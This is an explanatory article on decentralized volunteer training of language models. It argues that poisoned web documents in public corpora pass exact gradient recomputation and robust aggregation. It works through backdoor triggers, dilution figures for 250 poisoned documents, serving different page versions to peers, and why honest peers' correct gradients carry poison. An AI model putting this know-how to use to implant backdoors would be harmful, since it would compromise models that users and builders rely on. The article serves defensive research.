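# Poisoned public training data that passes gradient checks in volunteer training runs

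## How volunteer training runs divide work and obtain data

Volunteer computing splits one very large calculation across many people's machines. Owners of desktops, gaming PCs and small servers install a program that fetches a piece of the work, computes it and sends back the result. The best-known project, Folding@home, simulates proteins. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 700,000 volunteers took part in the project's COVID-19 effort in April 2020. A handful of groups now use volunteer computing to train language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text and can therefore write.

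Sharing out the training of a single model is harder than sharing out protein simulations, because the machines have to keep one large set of adjustable numbers, the model's parameters, synchronized over slow home connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that machines on typical 60-megabit upload links would need about 5,000 years to train a 671-billion-parameter model without bandwidth-saving methods. Those methods make training over the internet workable. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributed machines, most of them consumer graphics cards, helped to train Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, on 500 billion tokens of text between 14 May and 23 June 2026. This is still small by frontier standards. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet runs had used about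 a thousandth of the computation behind frontier models, but were growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold at the frontier.

### One training round

A model's parameters, also called weights, start out random. Training text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each represented by an integer. The training program has the model predict each next token and measures the error, called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, a list of how far and in which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss on that batch of text. The gradient depends on the current weights and the text, so two machines with the same weights and text should calculate the same gradient, apart from small rounding differences.

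Diskin and colleagues built the simplest shared version. Every participant, or peer, holds the same weights. Each computes gradients on its own portion of the text at its own pace until the group has processed a set number of examples. The peers then average their gradients and all make the same change to their weights. Diskin and colleagues describe this as mathematically equivalent to ordinary training with very large batches. When 40 volunteers trained a Bengali language model this way, the loss at each step was almost the same as in a conventional run.

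For large models an exchange after every batch takes too long, so newer runs let each peer work alone for a while. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, is a good case to follow, and Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give enough figures to reconstruct a round. All peers begin with identical weights. Each takes 30 training steps on its own shard, meaning the slice of the data that it has to work through. That comes to roughly 11.8 million tokens per peer, in a fixed window of 20 minutes. Since the peer updates its own copy of the weights as it goes, it ends up with weights slightly different from everybody else's. It subtracts them from the weights it started with, and the difference is its pseudo-gradient. The peer compresses this more than 146-fold and uploads it. Everyone then downloads the same selection of pseudo-gradients,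 averages them and applies the result:

new shared weights = old shared weights − α × average of (old shared weights − each peer's final weights)

Here α is a step size, which was 1 for most of the run. When α is 1, and ignoring compression, the old weights cancel out and the new shared weights are the average of the peers' trained copies. Any effect a peer's text had on its own copy therefore reaches every other peer in diluted form, and the next round starts from those weights. The exchange took about 70 seconds. With an average of 16.9 contributing peers, 1.1 trillion tokens works out to roughly 5,500 rounds.

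In the Pluralis-8B run, volunteers' graphics cards received arrays of intermediate numbers and never the text. Avraham and colleagues split the model into seven consecutive stages, and each contributed machine held a copy of one middle stage. Separate lightweight programs called trainers read the text and carried intermediate results from stage to stage. Machines that held the same stage kept their copies similar by averaging a rotating 5% of their weights every 20 steps, and they never exchanged gradients.

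### The parties to a run

Peers supply the computing power. The term "volunteer" is used loosely here because some runs pay their peers. Covenant-72B, for example, rewarded them through a blockchain. Some runs admit only participants on an approved list, while others, which their builders call permissionless, let anyone apply.

The operator is the group that starts the run, chooses the data and publishes the software. A validator checks or scores what the peers submit. The curator selects, filters and publishes the corpus, the collection of documents that the training text comes from. Curators often have no connection to the run and may not know it exists.

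One group can fill several of these roles. Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B, picked the corpus, decided which machines could join, and ran the first and last stages of the model on its own hardware. Its machines also did all the averaging, while contributed machines only sent their weights and received the average. Avraham and colleagues state that the run "was not decentralized", although they want the protocol to become so.

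Where a validator exists, it can decide whose work counts. Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet, in which the validator applies a submission to the model and measures how much the loss on a small sample of text improves. An earlier Gauntlet run, described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model and averaged only the 15 top-scoring submissions in each round. Its builders at first let the weights of peers and validators differ slightly, but this made submissions hard to compare, because a low score could mean either poor work or different starting weights.

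Even after scoring, a bad submission may get through. Robust aggregation methods combine updates in ways that limit the influence of a few abnormal ones. If twenty peers submit updates, nineteen with a size, or norm, of 1 and one with a norm of 100, the large update contributes 5 to a plain average, and the other nineteen together contribute at most 0.95. If the run first shrinks the large update to the median norm, it contributes 0.05, the same as each of the others. Lidin and colleagues scaled submissions by the median norm for this reason. Other schemes discard the most extreme values or use a median instead of a mean. All of these methods operate only on the submitted numbers, so an update of ordinary size and direction passes regardless of which documents produced it.

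### From a web page to a peer

Most of the text in these runs comes from crawls of the open web, in which a program visits pages, saves copies of them and follows their links. A document typically passes through six stages on its way into a model.

1. Website. Someone publishes or edits a page.
2. Crawler. A crawling organisation copies the page into a dated snapshot. Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation, publishes the snapshots on which many public corpora rest.
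3. Curator's filter. The curator removes duplicates and low-quality pages, and publishes what remains as a corpus.
4. Dataset host. A public repository stores the corpus and serves it for download.
5. Operator's tokenised shards. The operator downloads the corpus, converts the text to tokens and cuts it into shards.
6. Peer. A participant's machine downloads its shards and trains on them.

Actual runs differ slightly from this. The filtering can happen twice, as it did for Pluralis-8B. One round of curation reduced 96 Common Crawl snapshots to FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and another reduced that to FineWeb-Edu, an education-focused subset of 1.3 trillion tokens. Pluralis then divided this subset into 10,080 shards for its trainers. Link 5 can also be almost absent if peers stream a public dataset and tokenise it themselves. Lidin and colleagues prepared their shards centrally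 to spare peers the delay of tokenising during training and to keep the assignment of shards consistent, so that the validator can check against it.

By link 6, the document is five steps from its author and may be only a sequence of integers in a large file. A peer can turn the integers back into words if it has the tokeniser, the program that produced them. But the training round doesn't require this, and at 11.8 million tokens every 20 minutes, nobody could read fast enough to keep up.

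A peer can check with little computation that it has the right file by using a cryptographic hash, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and for a sound formula nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. Two people with copies of a shard can therefore compare the strings instead of the files. Some runs also use a hash to decide which peer gets which shard, because its output is hard to manipulate. A hash does not show whether the text is accurate or who wrote it.

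A poisoned document is one that somebody has placed in the corpus to change what the trained model does. The change may be general, such as a slant on some topic, or it may be a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. For example, an attacker could write forum posts in which an invented product code always comes just before advice to switch off a security setting. A model trained on enough of these posts might give sensible answers about security except when a user's question contains the code. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this, because testers have no reason to type the code.

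### The malicious peer and the outsider

The builders of volunteer runs have designed defenses against malicious peers, who might submit junk to collect a reward, copy someone else's submission, or craft an update that changes the shared weights in a harmful way. Diskin and colleagues admitted only participants on an allowlist. In the Pluralis system, an admission server checks that a joining machine runs an unmodified copy of the software, then issues a signed credential that expires unless the operator renews it. Gauntlet measures how much a submission reduces the loss on the peer's assigned text and on other text, and gives a negative score if the loss falls more on the other text.

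These cases include a peer that secretly replaces its assigned text with its own poisoned text. Its arithmetic may be correct, but its update is false because it was not computed from the assigned data.

An outsider can alter the data without joining the run, for example by editing a page at link 1 or getting into the curator's account at link 4. The poisoned document then passes down the chain into a shard that the operator hands to an honest peer. That peer does what the operator asked and submits a true result, so there is no false update to catch and no participant to ban. Avraham and colleagues use the word "poison" differently. Their participants who might "poison the shared model state" are people inside the run, and their admission checks apply to those people. Over 40 days Pluralis received 3.3 million join requests from 612 internet addresses and let in 208 of those clients, but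 these figures would not include someone who had edited a web page before the crawl.

The outsider has much less control than a malicious peer, which in a run like Covenant-72B can choose when to attack and inspect the shared weights after each round. The outsider's page has to be crawled, pass the curator's filter and end up in a shard that the run uses. Pluralis-8B trained on 500 billion of FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens, drawn from shuffled shards, so a document in the corpus had roughly a 38% chance of reaching the model.

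## What gradient recomputation and hash-assigned data prove

Since the same weights and text should give the same gradient, anyone who has both can repeat a peer's calculation and see whether the numbers match. This is gradient recomputation, and a little notation helps to state what a match proves. Let θ be the shared weights at the start of a round and D the data that the run has assigned to the peer. Let F be the procedure that the operator prescribes, including the loss function, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), its settings and any random seeds. An exact check accepts an update u if, and only if,

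u = F(θ, D)

In a run that exchanges plain gradients, F(θ, D) is the gradient of the average loss on D. In a run like Covenant-72B, it would be the pseudo-gradient produced by local steps that go through D in a fixed order. A gradient is honestly computed if it satisfies the equation.

A model with a single weight shows what the check catches. Suppose the model predicts y as θ × x, the current θ is 1, the loss is the squared error, and D is one example with x = 2 and y = 6. The model predicts 2, so the loss is 16 and the gradient is 2x(θx − y) = −16. A validator with the same θ and the same example also gets −16. If the peer sends +16, the validator rejects it. If the peer changes y to −6 and computes the gradient correctly, it gets 32, and the validator rejects that too, because it reads y = 6 from the dataset. The validator accepts −16 whether or not 6 was a sensible value to put in the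 dataset.

This check works only if the peer and the validator use the same θ, F and D, and their machines produce identical numbers from identical inputs. Developers have ensured this in different ways, and some have replaced the exact equation with a test that takes less compute.

### Peers that check each other at random

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol in which peers check one another without a trusted server. It assumes that fewer than half of the peers are malicious. Malicious peers may collude and know everything about the run except the honest peers' private keys and the inner workings of a shared random number generator. Every peer can read the whole training set.

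One training step goes like this:

1. Each peer draws its batch from the dataset using a public seed, hash(r‖i). Here r is a random number that the peers generated together at the end of the previous step, i is the peer's own number, and ‖ means writing one after the other. Anyone who knows r can work out every peer's batch.
2. The peer computes its gradient, cuts it into as many parts as there are peers, and broadcasts a hash of each part. From then on it is committed, because different numbers would not match the hashes.
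3. The peers exchange parts. Peer 5, for example, collects everybody's fifth part, combines them with a clipping rule that shortens outliers, and sends the result to the others.
4. The peers generate a new r, which selects some of them as validators and an equal number as targets.
5. Each validator skips its own next gradient. It recomputes the target's last gradient from the same weights and seed, and compares the hashes.
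6. If the hashes differ, the validator broadcasts an accusation and all the other peers repeat the calculation. They ban the target if its hashes were wrong and the accuser if they were right.

A peer has to commit in step 2, and nobody can know whom the validators will check until step 4, so a peer cannot cheat only in the rounds when it won't be checked. A separate test, based on a random projection of the gradients, catches peers that cheat while combining other peers' parts.

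All of this works only if no peer can steer r. Each peer picks a random string, broadcasts a hash of it, and reveals the string only after everyone's hash has arrived. The peers check the strings against the hashes, then combine them bit by bit with XOR to get r. Flipping one input bit of an XOR always flips the output bit, so one honestly random string is enough to make r unpredictable. A malicious peer that sees an unwelcome result coming might force a new draw by refusing to reveal its string, but the others can ban it before they draw again.

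One validator checks one peer at each step. With 16 peers, 7 of them malicious, a given attacker has a 1 in 16 chance of being checked and a 9 in 15 chance that the validator is honest, so its chance of being caught is 3.75% per step. An attacker that cheats at every step would have about a 2% chance of surviving 100 steps, and that chance falls further as other malicious peers drop out.

The main experiment used the same set-up. Gorbunov and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Seven of the 16 peers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step until the others banned them. The researchers tried six attacks and repeated each experiment five times. In some attacks, the peers sent their true gradient with the sign reversed or a large vector in a random direction, both multiplied by 1,000. In the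 subtlest attack, the colluding peers kept their values within the normal spread of honest gradients.

The honest peers usually removed all seven attackers within 150 steps. With strong clipping, one validator per step was enough for training to recover from five of the six attacks. The sixth, a subtle attack, needed two validators, which takes up an eighth of the group's computing power. The existing defenses tested for comparison, such as taking medians at a trusted server, failed against most of the attacks. When nobody attacked, strong clipping lowered the final test accuracy by 0.6%. Attackers that cheated only once every ten steps lasted longer, but their peak damage was lower.

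The method also worked on text, although the evidence is weaker. The group trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, first with 7 malicious peers out of 16 and then with 31 out of 64. In the larger test, the honest peers banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal curve after about 150 steps. Because of the cost, the researchers tried only two attacks at this size and ran each once.

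In one of the image experiments, the attackers computed correct gradients on altered data and sent those. They had replaced each label l with 9 − l, so that class 0 became class 9. Like changing 6 to −6 in the example above, this failed because the validators took their labels from the public dataset.

The protocol could not work without that common dataset. A validator has to be able to read its target's batch, so the data can't be private. Gorbunov and colleagues also cite a proof by He, Karimireddy and Jaggi that no method can guarantee training to arbitrarily high accuracy if honest peers train on different kinds of data. The honest peers' gradients then differ even without an attack, and malicious peers can hide a shift of about the same size among those differences. With a common dataset, Gorbunov and colleagues can prove that training approaches a good solution despite the attackers,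 but "good" here means a low average loss over the dataset, whatever it contains.

A banned attacker can come back under a new name, or one person can register many times. The researchers therefore propose a probation period, in which a newcomer's gradients don't count until validators have approved T of them. If T is 10 and an attacker splits one graphics card between two identities, each identity gives a correct gradient half the time and passes probation with probability 0.5¹⁰. The attacker ends up with 0.002 trusted identities on average, compared with one if it had used the card to compute honestly for a single identity. This is a heuristic, and the researchers' convergence proofs do not cover it.

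The protocol applies to runs where every peer holds the whole model. *SENTINEL* (2026) proposes separate integrity checks for models split into consecutive stages, as Pluralis-8B was, and reports F1 scores above 90%. F1 combines the share of attackers caught with the share of accusations that are correct.

### Refereed disputes and reproducible arithmetic

Comparing hashes treats any difference between gradients as a mismatch, even one caused by rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. A machine that keeps four digits and adds 1000 + 0.4 gets 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. A graphics card splits sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different cards split them differently. Two honest peers with different cards can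 therefore get slightly different gradients and completely different hashes. Gorbunov and colleagues used the same model of card for all 16 machines in their text experiment. Volunteers use whatever cards they own, so a rule that bans peers for mismatched hashes would soon ban honest ones.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem as part of a scheme for outsourced training. A client, who in a volunteer run would be the operator, gives two or more computing providers the same job, with the initial weights, training data, optimizer and batch size specified. If all providers return the same result, the client accepts it. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power determines who is wrong.

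The referee can do this with little computation because two calculations that start from the same state and end differently must first differ at some step. Suppose the job has 8,000 training steps. Each provider sends the referee hashes of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints (saved states of the model and optimizer). The referee finds the first 400-step interval that ends with different hashes. The providers rerun that interval and send a hash every 20 steps, then rerun the first 20-step stretch that ends with different hashes and send a hash for each step. This isolates the disputed step, and each provider repeats about 5% of the job.

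Recomputing even a single training step of a large model is still too much for the referee. But a step is a sequence of smaller operations, mostly matrix multiplications, and the providers send hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first operation on which they differ. If they disagree about the input, the provider with the right one can prove that it belongs to the state both had accepted. If they agree on the input but not the output, the referee carries out that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

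A provider that swapped in other text would lose the dispute, since the referee can access the data the client specified. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest, a weaker condition than the honest majority that Gorbunov and colleagues' method requires. If all the providers return the same wrong answer, no dispute arises and the client accepts it.

The alternatives to doing all the work at least twice have worse problems. A cryptographic proof would let one provider show that it did the work correctly, but Arun and colleagues report that such a proof takes about 15 minutes per training step for a network of 125 million parameters. Proof-of-learning requires much less computation, because the verifier reruns only the stretches of logged training where the weights changed most, but researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on it.

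To make honest results match, Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library of operations that add numbers in the same order on every card. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a sum of products. RepOps fixes the order of addition within each entry but lets the card compute different entries at the same time. Training a one-billion-parameter model with RepOps took 67% longer than with standard software on an A100, a data-centre card, and 374% longer on the smaller T4.

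RepOps, as described in 2025, works on a single card with 32-bit numbers. Current models mostly train on many cards at once, with fewer bits per number. Each peer in Covenant-72B had at least eight B200 cards, so this version could not have checked a peer's work. Gensyn, the company behind Verde, has since packaged the library for inference, which means running a finished model. *Introducing REE* says the library is needed because the usual settings for repeatable results help on one type of hardware but don't carry over to another.

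Other researchers accept small differences. *TAO* (2025) sets error bounds for each operation in inference and rejects results that fall outside them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies the idea to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It uses hashes to show that nobody has tampered with the recorded data, and a numerical tolerance to show that the computation was right. With a tolerance ε, the standard for acceptance becomes

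distance between u and F(θ, D) ≤ ε

Such a check works on ordinary hardware, but it lets a dishonest peer shift its update by up to ε. How much harm the peer can do depends on how small the designers can make ε and on whether small deviations add up over thousands of rounds.

### Scoring updates by their effect

Recomputing a Covenant-72B peer's contribution would occupy hardware like the peer's own for about as long as the original round. Gauntlet avoids this cost because its validator only measures how much an update lowers the loss. For a peer's pseudo-gradient Δ and a small sample of text D, the formula is

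LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

where L is the average loss. If the loss falls from 3.00 to 2.98, the score is 0.02, and a harmful update gets a negative score. The factor β is a step size that the validator sets lower than the one in actual training, because a single peer's update is noisier than the average of many.

LossScores vary a lot from round to round, even when a peer's behavior doesn't change, so the validator uses only the peers' ranking. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, it compared five peers per round on random text and passed their order to OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. Each peer's rating, called its LossRating, is based on many such comparisons.

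On its own this would reward theft. Peers upload their pseudo-gradients to storage that everybody can read, so a lazy peer could copy a good one before the round closes and get an equally good score. The comparison of assigned with random text is there to prevent this. Each peer gets its own subset of the data in each round, and the validator uses the two LossScores to update a running score:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(LossScore on assigned data − LossScore on random data)

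The sign is +1 or −1, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how slowly earlier results fade. If γ is 0.9, for example, a new peer that starts at zero and gets +1 ten times in a row reaches 0.65. An update tends to help most on the text that produced it, so μ should rise for peers that use their assigned data. For a copier, the assigned subset is no different from random text, so the signs cancel out and μ stays near zero.

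The final score is μ × LossRating, so a copier with an excellent rating still scores close to zero. The validator also runs quick checks on a larger number of peers, and multiplies a peer's μ by 0.75 if it submits late, sends data in the wrong format, or has weights that appear to be more than three updates out of step. Four such failures in a row leave less than a third of the score. Payment rises with the square of a peer's margin over the lowest scorer, to make running one strong peer more attractive than running several weak ones.

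None of this proves that Δ = F(θ, D), and Gauntlet's builders intended that. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* contrasts Gauntlet with Verde and proof-of-learning, which don't let peers improve on the instructions. Gauntlet lets peers change their local settings or process more data than the standard script does. In a simulation, a peer that trained on 800,000 tokens per round clearly outscored one that trained on 400,000.

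As a result, the builders don't know exactly what data their model was trained on. They estimate that the 1.2-billion-parameter model saw between 100 and 200 billion tokens, because they couldn't control how much each participant processed. A peer that mixed text of its own choosing into its assigned data would presumably pass if its update lowered the loss on random text and lowered it more on the assigned text. A good μ is evidence that the assigned data contributed to the update, but it doesn't rule out that other data did too.

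Even this weaker claim has had only limited testing. In the published simulations, LossRating distinguishes between an ordinary peer, one that processes more data, and one that is three steps behind. The simulations don't include a copier, so they don't test μ. The builders also acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may escape the scoring, and that a single bad update can do harm before the peer's score falls.

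Gauntlet also requires more trust in particular parties than the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues. Validators on Bittensor, the blockchain network that hosted the runs, deposit tokens, and the validator with the largest deposit publishes the list of peers whose updates everyone averages. Covenant AI, which trained Covenant-72B, has since left the network, and its founder called the promise that no single entity controls Bittensor "a lie", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*.

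### Why peers don't choose their own data

Recomputation proves little unless someone other than the peer has fixed the data D. If a run let peers choose their own batches, a peer could wait for someone else's gradient, name the same batch and submit a copy. The copy would pass even an exact check of the arithmetic, although the group would gain nothing from it. A peer could also choose a batch with hardly any text, for which computing a correct gradient takes almost no work.

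A peer that wanted to steer the model could do more damage if it chose its own data. It could search the corpus for text that pushes the model in the desired direction and train on that text in every round, and each of its gradients would be correct. If it were instead assigned one random shard per round, and 10 of the 10,000 shards suited its purpose, it would get a suitable shard about once in 1,000 rounds.

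Hash-assigned data removes these options. In the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, hash(r‖i) determines the batch, and the peer cannot control r, or i once it has joined. A copied gradient fails the check because it was computed from another peer's seed. In Verde, the client chooses the data. In Gauntlet, the validator derives the assignment from a seed, the peer's identity and the round number, but the peer can still add other text. Lidin and colleagues note that the subsets in Covenant-72B could overlap. If they do, a copied update may also help on part of the copier's own data, which would make copying somewhat harder to detect.

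Hash assignment draws from the corpus the operator supplied, so it prevents peers from influencing which documents the group trains on but doesn't affect what those documents contain. The table shows how much each design proves.

| Design | What acceptance establishes about the computation | What the design takes for granted about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Random spot checks (Gorbunov and colleagues) | A gradient that an honest validator has checked equals F(θ, D) exactly. Peers that keep cheating are very likely to lose their place, provided that most peers are honest. | All peers can read the same public dataset, and a low average loss on it is the goal of training. |
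| Verde (Arun and colleagues) | The result is the one that the client's instructions produce, if at least one provider is honest and all machines round identically. | The client has specified the data it wants, and the referee has access to them. |
| Gauntlet (*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*) | The update lowers the loss on sampled text and, over many rounds, tends to lower it more on the assigned text. The peer may have used other text as well. | A lower loss on text sampled from the corpus counts as an improvement, and the assigned text is worth learning. |

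## Why a correct gradient can still carry poison

An exact gradient check compares a peer's update with F(θ, D) and takes the data D as given. The case that poison can pass it rests on four premises:

1. The check accepts an update if, and only if, it is the result of the prescribed calculation on the assigned data.
2. The peer and the validator read the same bytes.
3. Some of the assigned documents are poisoned.
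4. Training on those documents implants the behaviour that their author wanted.

If all four hold, honest peers will submit updates that implant the behaviour, and the validator will accept them. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, note that this kind of training carries an "inherent assumption of absolute security regarding the data providers". They worry most about attackers who tamper with the numbers passed between machines, and their remedy is to do part of the calculation twice. This would not catch poisoned data, because two machines that process the same poisoned text will get the same result.

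Premises 3 and 4 are factual claims about public corpora and how models learn, and are taken as true for now in the argument below. Premises 1 and 2 are about the check itself, and neither holds in every design.

### When the check is loose

A check that compares hashes on reproducible arithmetic satisfies premise 1 exactly, but most practical checks don't. *OVIG* (2026) treats bit-for-bit replay as difficult to deploy in optimized training environments. Its verifier replays training on different hardware, measures how far the gradients differ, and accepts differences up to a limit set by measuring honest machines.

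This matters little to the argument, which needs only the "if" in premise 1. A tolerant check accepts F(θ, D) and some other updates near it, so a correct gradient of poisoned text still passes. The "only if" protects the run against dishonest peers. Loosening it lets them submit slightly incorrect updates, but doesn't make poisoning any harder for the outsider.

Gauntlet, the loss-based scoring behind Covenant-72B, is a looser check that can leave out honest updates and favor poisoned ones. Lidin and colleagues report that an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and the run used 16.9 of them, so roughly three in ten had no effect. Some poisoned documents would be dropped with the unused updates, but only by chance. The validator ranks updates on random text, and if that text happened to include a poisoned document, an update trained on that document would score better.

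### When the peer and the validator read different text

Premise 2 holds for Covenant-72B's centrally prepared shards and for the common dataset that Gorbunov and colleagues assume, because nobody has to visit a website during training.

Suppose a run instead gave its peers a list of web addresses and let them fetch the pages themselves. A peer downloads a page at 10:00, the site's owner edits it at 10:10, and the validator downloads it at 10:20. Both compute correct gradients for the version they downloaded, but the hashes differ, so the validator accuses the peer. Under Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, all the other peers then repeat the calculation. They also fetch the edited page, so they agree with the validator and ban an honest participant. This scenario is inferred from the protocol's rules, not observed, and Gorbunov and colleagues never proposed using the protocol on live pages.

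A peer and a validator could get different text from the same page without any attack, for example if the page prints today's date or shows a different version in each country. A hostile site owner could also cause the mismatch on purpose, by serving one text to a particular peer's internet address and another to everyone else. If the peer got a poisoned version and the validator a clean one, the mismatch would keep the poisoned update out, but the run would then ban the peer and leave the page on the list.

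Fetching all the data once and training on the stored copy lets honest peers pass the gradient checks, but if that copy is poisoned, they all train on the same poison.

### Why no peer stands out

Robust aggregation might look like a second line of defense, but it works only if poisoned updates look different from clean ones.

Let ε be the share of the corpus's tokens that comes from poisoned documents. At the current weights, let g_clean be the average gradient on the clean tokens and g_poison the average gradient on the poisoned ones. If the run assigns data at random and weights all tokens equally, the expected gradient of every peer is

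(1 − ε) g_clean + ε g_poison

Take a model with one weight, where g_clean is 2, g_poison is −50 and ε is 1%. Each peer's expected gradient is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 50 = 1.48. If the batches are large, twenty honest peers will all send values close to 1.48 rather than the clean gradient of 2, so the mean, median and trimmed mean will all be about 1.48.

When peers take several local steps before they report, the formula is no longer exact, because each step changes the weights for the next. The conclusion still holds because all peers start from the same weights and draw from the same corpus, so their expected pseudo-gradients are equal.

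The usual definition of robustness leads to the same result. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) defines a rule that tolerates f bad workers out of n as one whose output stays close to the average of any n − f updates. How close depends on how much those updates vary. If every peer is honest and the corpus is poisoned, that average contains the poison, and a better rule reproduces it more faithfully.

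Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, worked out how much harm remains. In their model, f of the n workers have entirely corrupt data, and each of the others has m data points, of which an attacker may have altered b. The best error that any algorithm can guarantee is of the order of

(f/n) × (ζ²/μ) + (b/m) × (σ²/μ)

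The error is how far the final loss on the honest data is above its minimum. ζ² measures how much the data differ between honest workers, σ² measures how much the gradients vary within one worker's data, and μ describes the shape of the loss function. If the workers all have the same data, ζ is zero and the first term disappears, so an honest majority can outvote a corrupt minority. The second term remains even if f is zero, and recruiting more peers doesn't reduce it because it doesn't contain n.

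The proof that nobody can do better uses a dataset that could have arisen in two ways. In a small version, the dataset is nine zeros and one 9, and the learner has to estimate the average of the honest numbers, knowing that an attacker may have altered one of the ten. If the 9 is fake, the honest average is 0. If one of the zeros is fake, the honest numbers are eight zeros and a 9, and their average is 1. The dataset looks the same either way, so any estimate is off by at least 0.5 in at least one of the two cases. Adding more workers doesn't reduce this error if they all have copies of the same ten numbers.

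Farhadkhani and colleagues also give a method that achieves this error. Each worker computes a separate gradient for each of its data points and, for each weight, discards the b largest and b smallest values before averaging. The server then trims the workers' results in the same way. The workers trim first because the server receives only averages, in which the poison is already mixed with everything else. This would take a lot of computing resources for a large language model. A Covenant-72B peer processes 192 sequences in each local step, and storing all 192 gradients of 72 billion numbers at once would take about 28 terabytes at two bytes per number.

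The theorem covers a class of well-behaved loss functions and attackers who want to make the model worse in general. The 2024 paper leaves targeted attacks to future work, so the theorem gives no guarantee against a backdoor, which can work without raising the average loss.

### When poison arrives in one lump

The mixture formula assumes a shuffled corpus. If the shards keep the order of the crawl, pages from one website may sit together, and an outsider who controls the site could fill much of a single shard. The peer that gets this shard will send an unusual update, which a robust rule may well suppress. Any suspicion would wrongly fall on the peer, which did what the operator asked and would be cleared by an exact recomputation.

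Unshuffled shards also make honest peers' updates differ. One peer may have legal judgments and another recipes, so a rule that suppresses unusual updates will suppress some honest ones too. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) studied workers that follow the procedure correctly on data with false labels. They prove that if the honest workers' data differ enough, plain averaging has a smaller error than the leading robust rules, including centered clipping, which the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues uses.

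Suppose eight honest peers have different data, so four send +1 and four send −1, and their average is 0. A ninth peer has poisoned data and sends +1. The mean of all nine is 0.11, but the median is 1. If the ninth peer could send any value, such as 100, the mean would rise to 11.1 and the median would still be 1. Robust rules such as the median help against a peer that can do this, but a peer whose gradient the validator has recomputed can't send an arbitrary 100. Peng and colleagues' result relies on a limit of this kind, because it assumes that the poisoned gradients stay within a bounded distance of the honest ones.

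Their theory and experiments concern classification and general learning error, so they don't show how the two kinds of rule compare against a backdoor in a language model. They do give an operator reason to doubt that leaving a corpus unshuffled is a good way to catch poison. The 2024 bound of Farhadkhani and colleagues adds to that doubt, because it implies that for an equal share of corrupted data, poison that fills a few workers' datasets can do more general harm than poison spread evenly, if the workers' data differ a lot.

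### How thinly 250 documents spread in Covenant-72B

In Covenant-72B, each peer processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each of 30 steps per round:

192 × 2,048 × 30 = 11,796,480 tokens

The main phase of training covered about 1.09 trillion tokens. At 11.8 million tokens per peer-round (one peer's work in one round), that is about 92,400 peer-rounds. Suppose an outsider had placed 250 documents in the corpus, and the run used each of them once, within a single peer's batch. At most 250 peer-rounds, or 0.27%, would include one of the documents. Lidin and colleagues say that the peers' assignments could overlap, and a document assigned to several peers would appear in more peer-rounds.

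Even the peers that received poisoned documents would see little sign of them. If each document filled a whole sequence, it would be one of 5,760 that the peer processed that round. With random assignment, there is about a 71% chance that no peer would ever get two of the documents in the same round. The 250 documents would total 512,000 tokens, or one in every 2.1 million, so ε is roughly 0.00000047.

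With poison this sparse, most peers have none in a given round, so an affected peer's update differs slightly from the others. Whether an aggregator could detect the difference depends on how much honest peers' updates vary. A peer's update can be approximated as the average of N independent gradients, one per sequence, with a typical spread of s. The average then varies by about s/√N from peer to peer, while one poisoned sequence whose gradient deviates by d shifts it by d/N. The shift equals the normal variation only if d is √N times s, which for N = 5,760 means the poisoned sequence would have to deviate about 76 times as much as an ordinary one.

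These figures show dilution, but experiments are needed to find out whether a 72-billion-parameter model would learn a backdoor from 250 documents. The run's compression adds another unknown. From every 4,096 values in its pseudo-gradient, a peer sends only the 64 largest in magnitude. It keeps the rest, shrinks them by 5% and adds them to the next round's changes. A faint trace of one document might therefore arrive late or only in part, but the same is true of rare, accurate facts, and models still learn some of those.

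Dilution also depends on which part of the data the outsider reaches. Covenant-72B finished its pre-training with about 14.2 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. If the batch settings stayed the same, those tokens would fill only about 1,200 peer-rounds, and 250 documents could appear in a fifth of them.

### Is a correct gradient less dangerous than a false one?

Researchers call a worker Byzantine if it may send anything, and have long treated such workers as a worse threat than poisoned data. A worker with poisoned data can only send gradients that some dataset produces. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that in one setting this restriction does not limit what the attacker can achieve.

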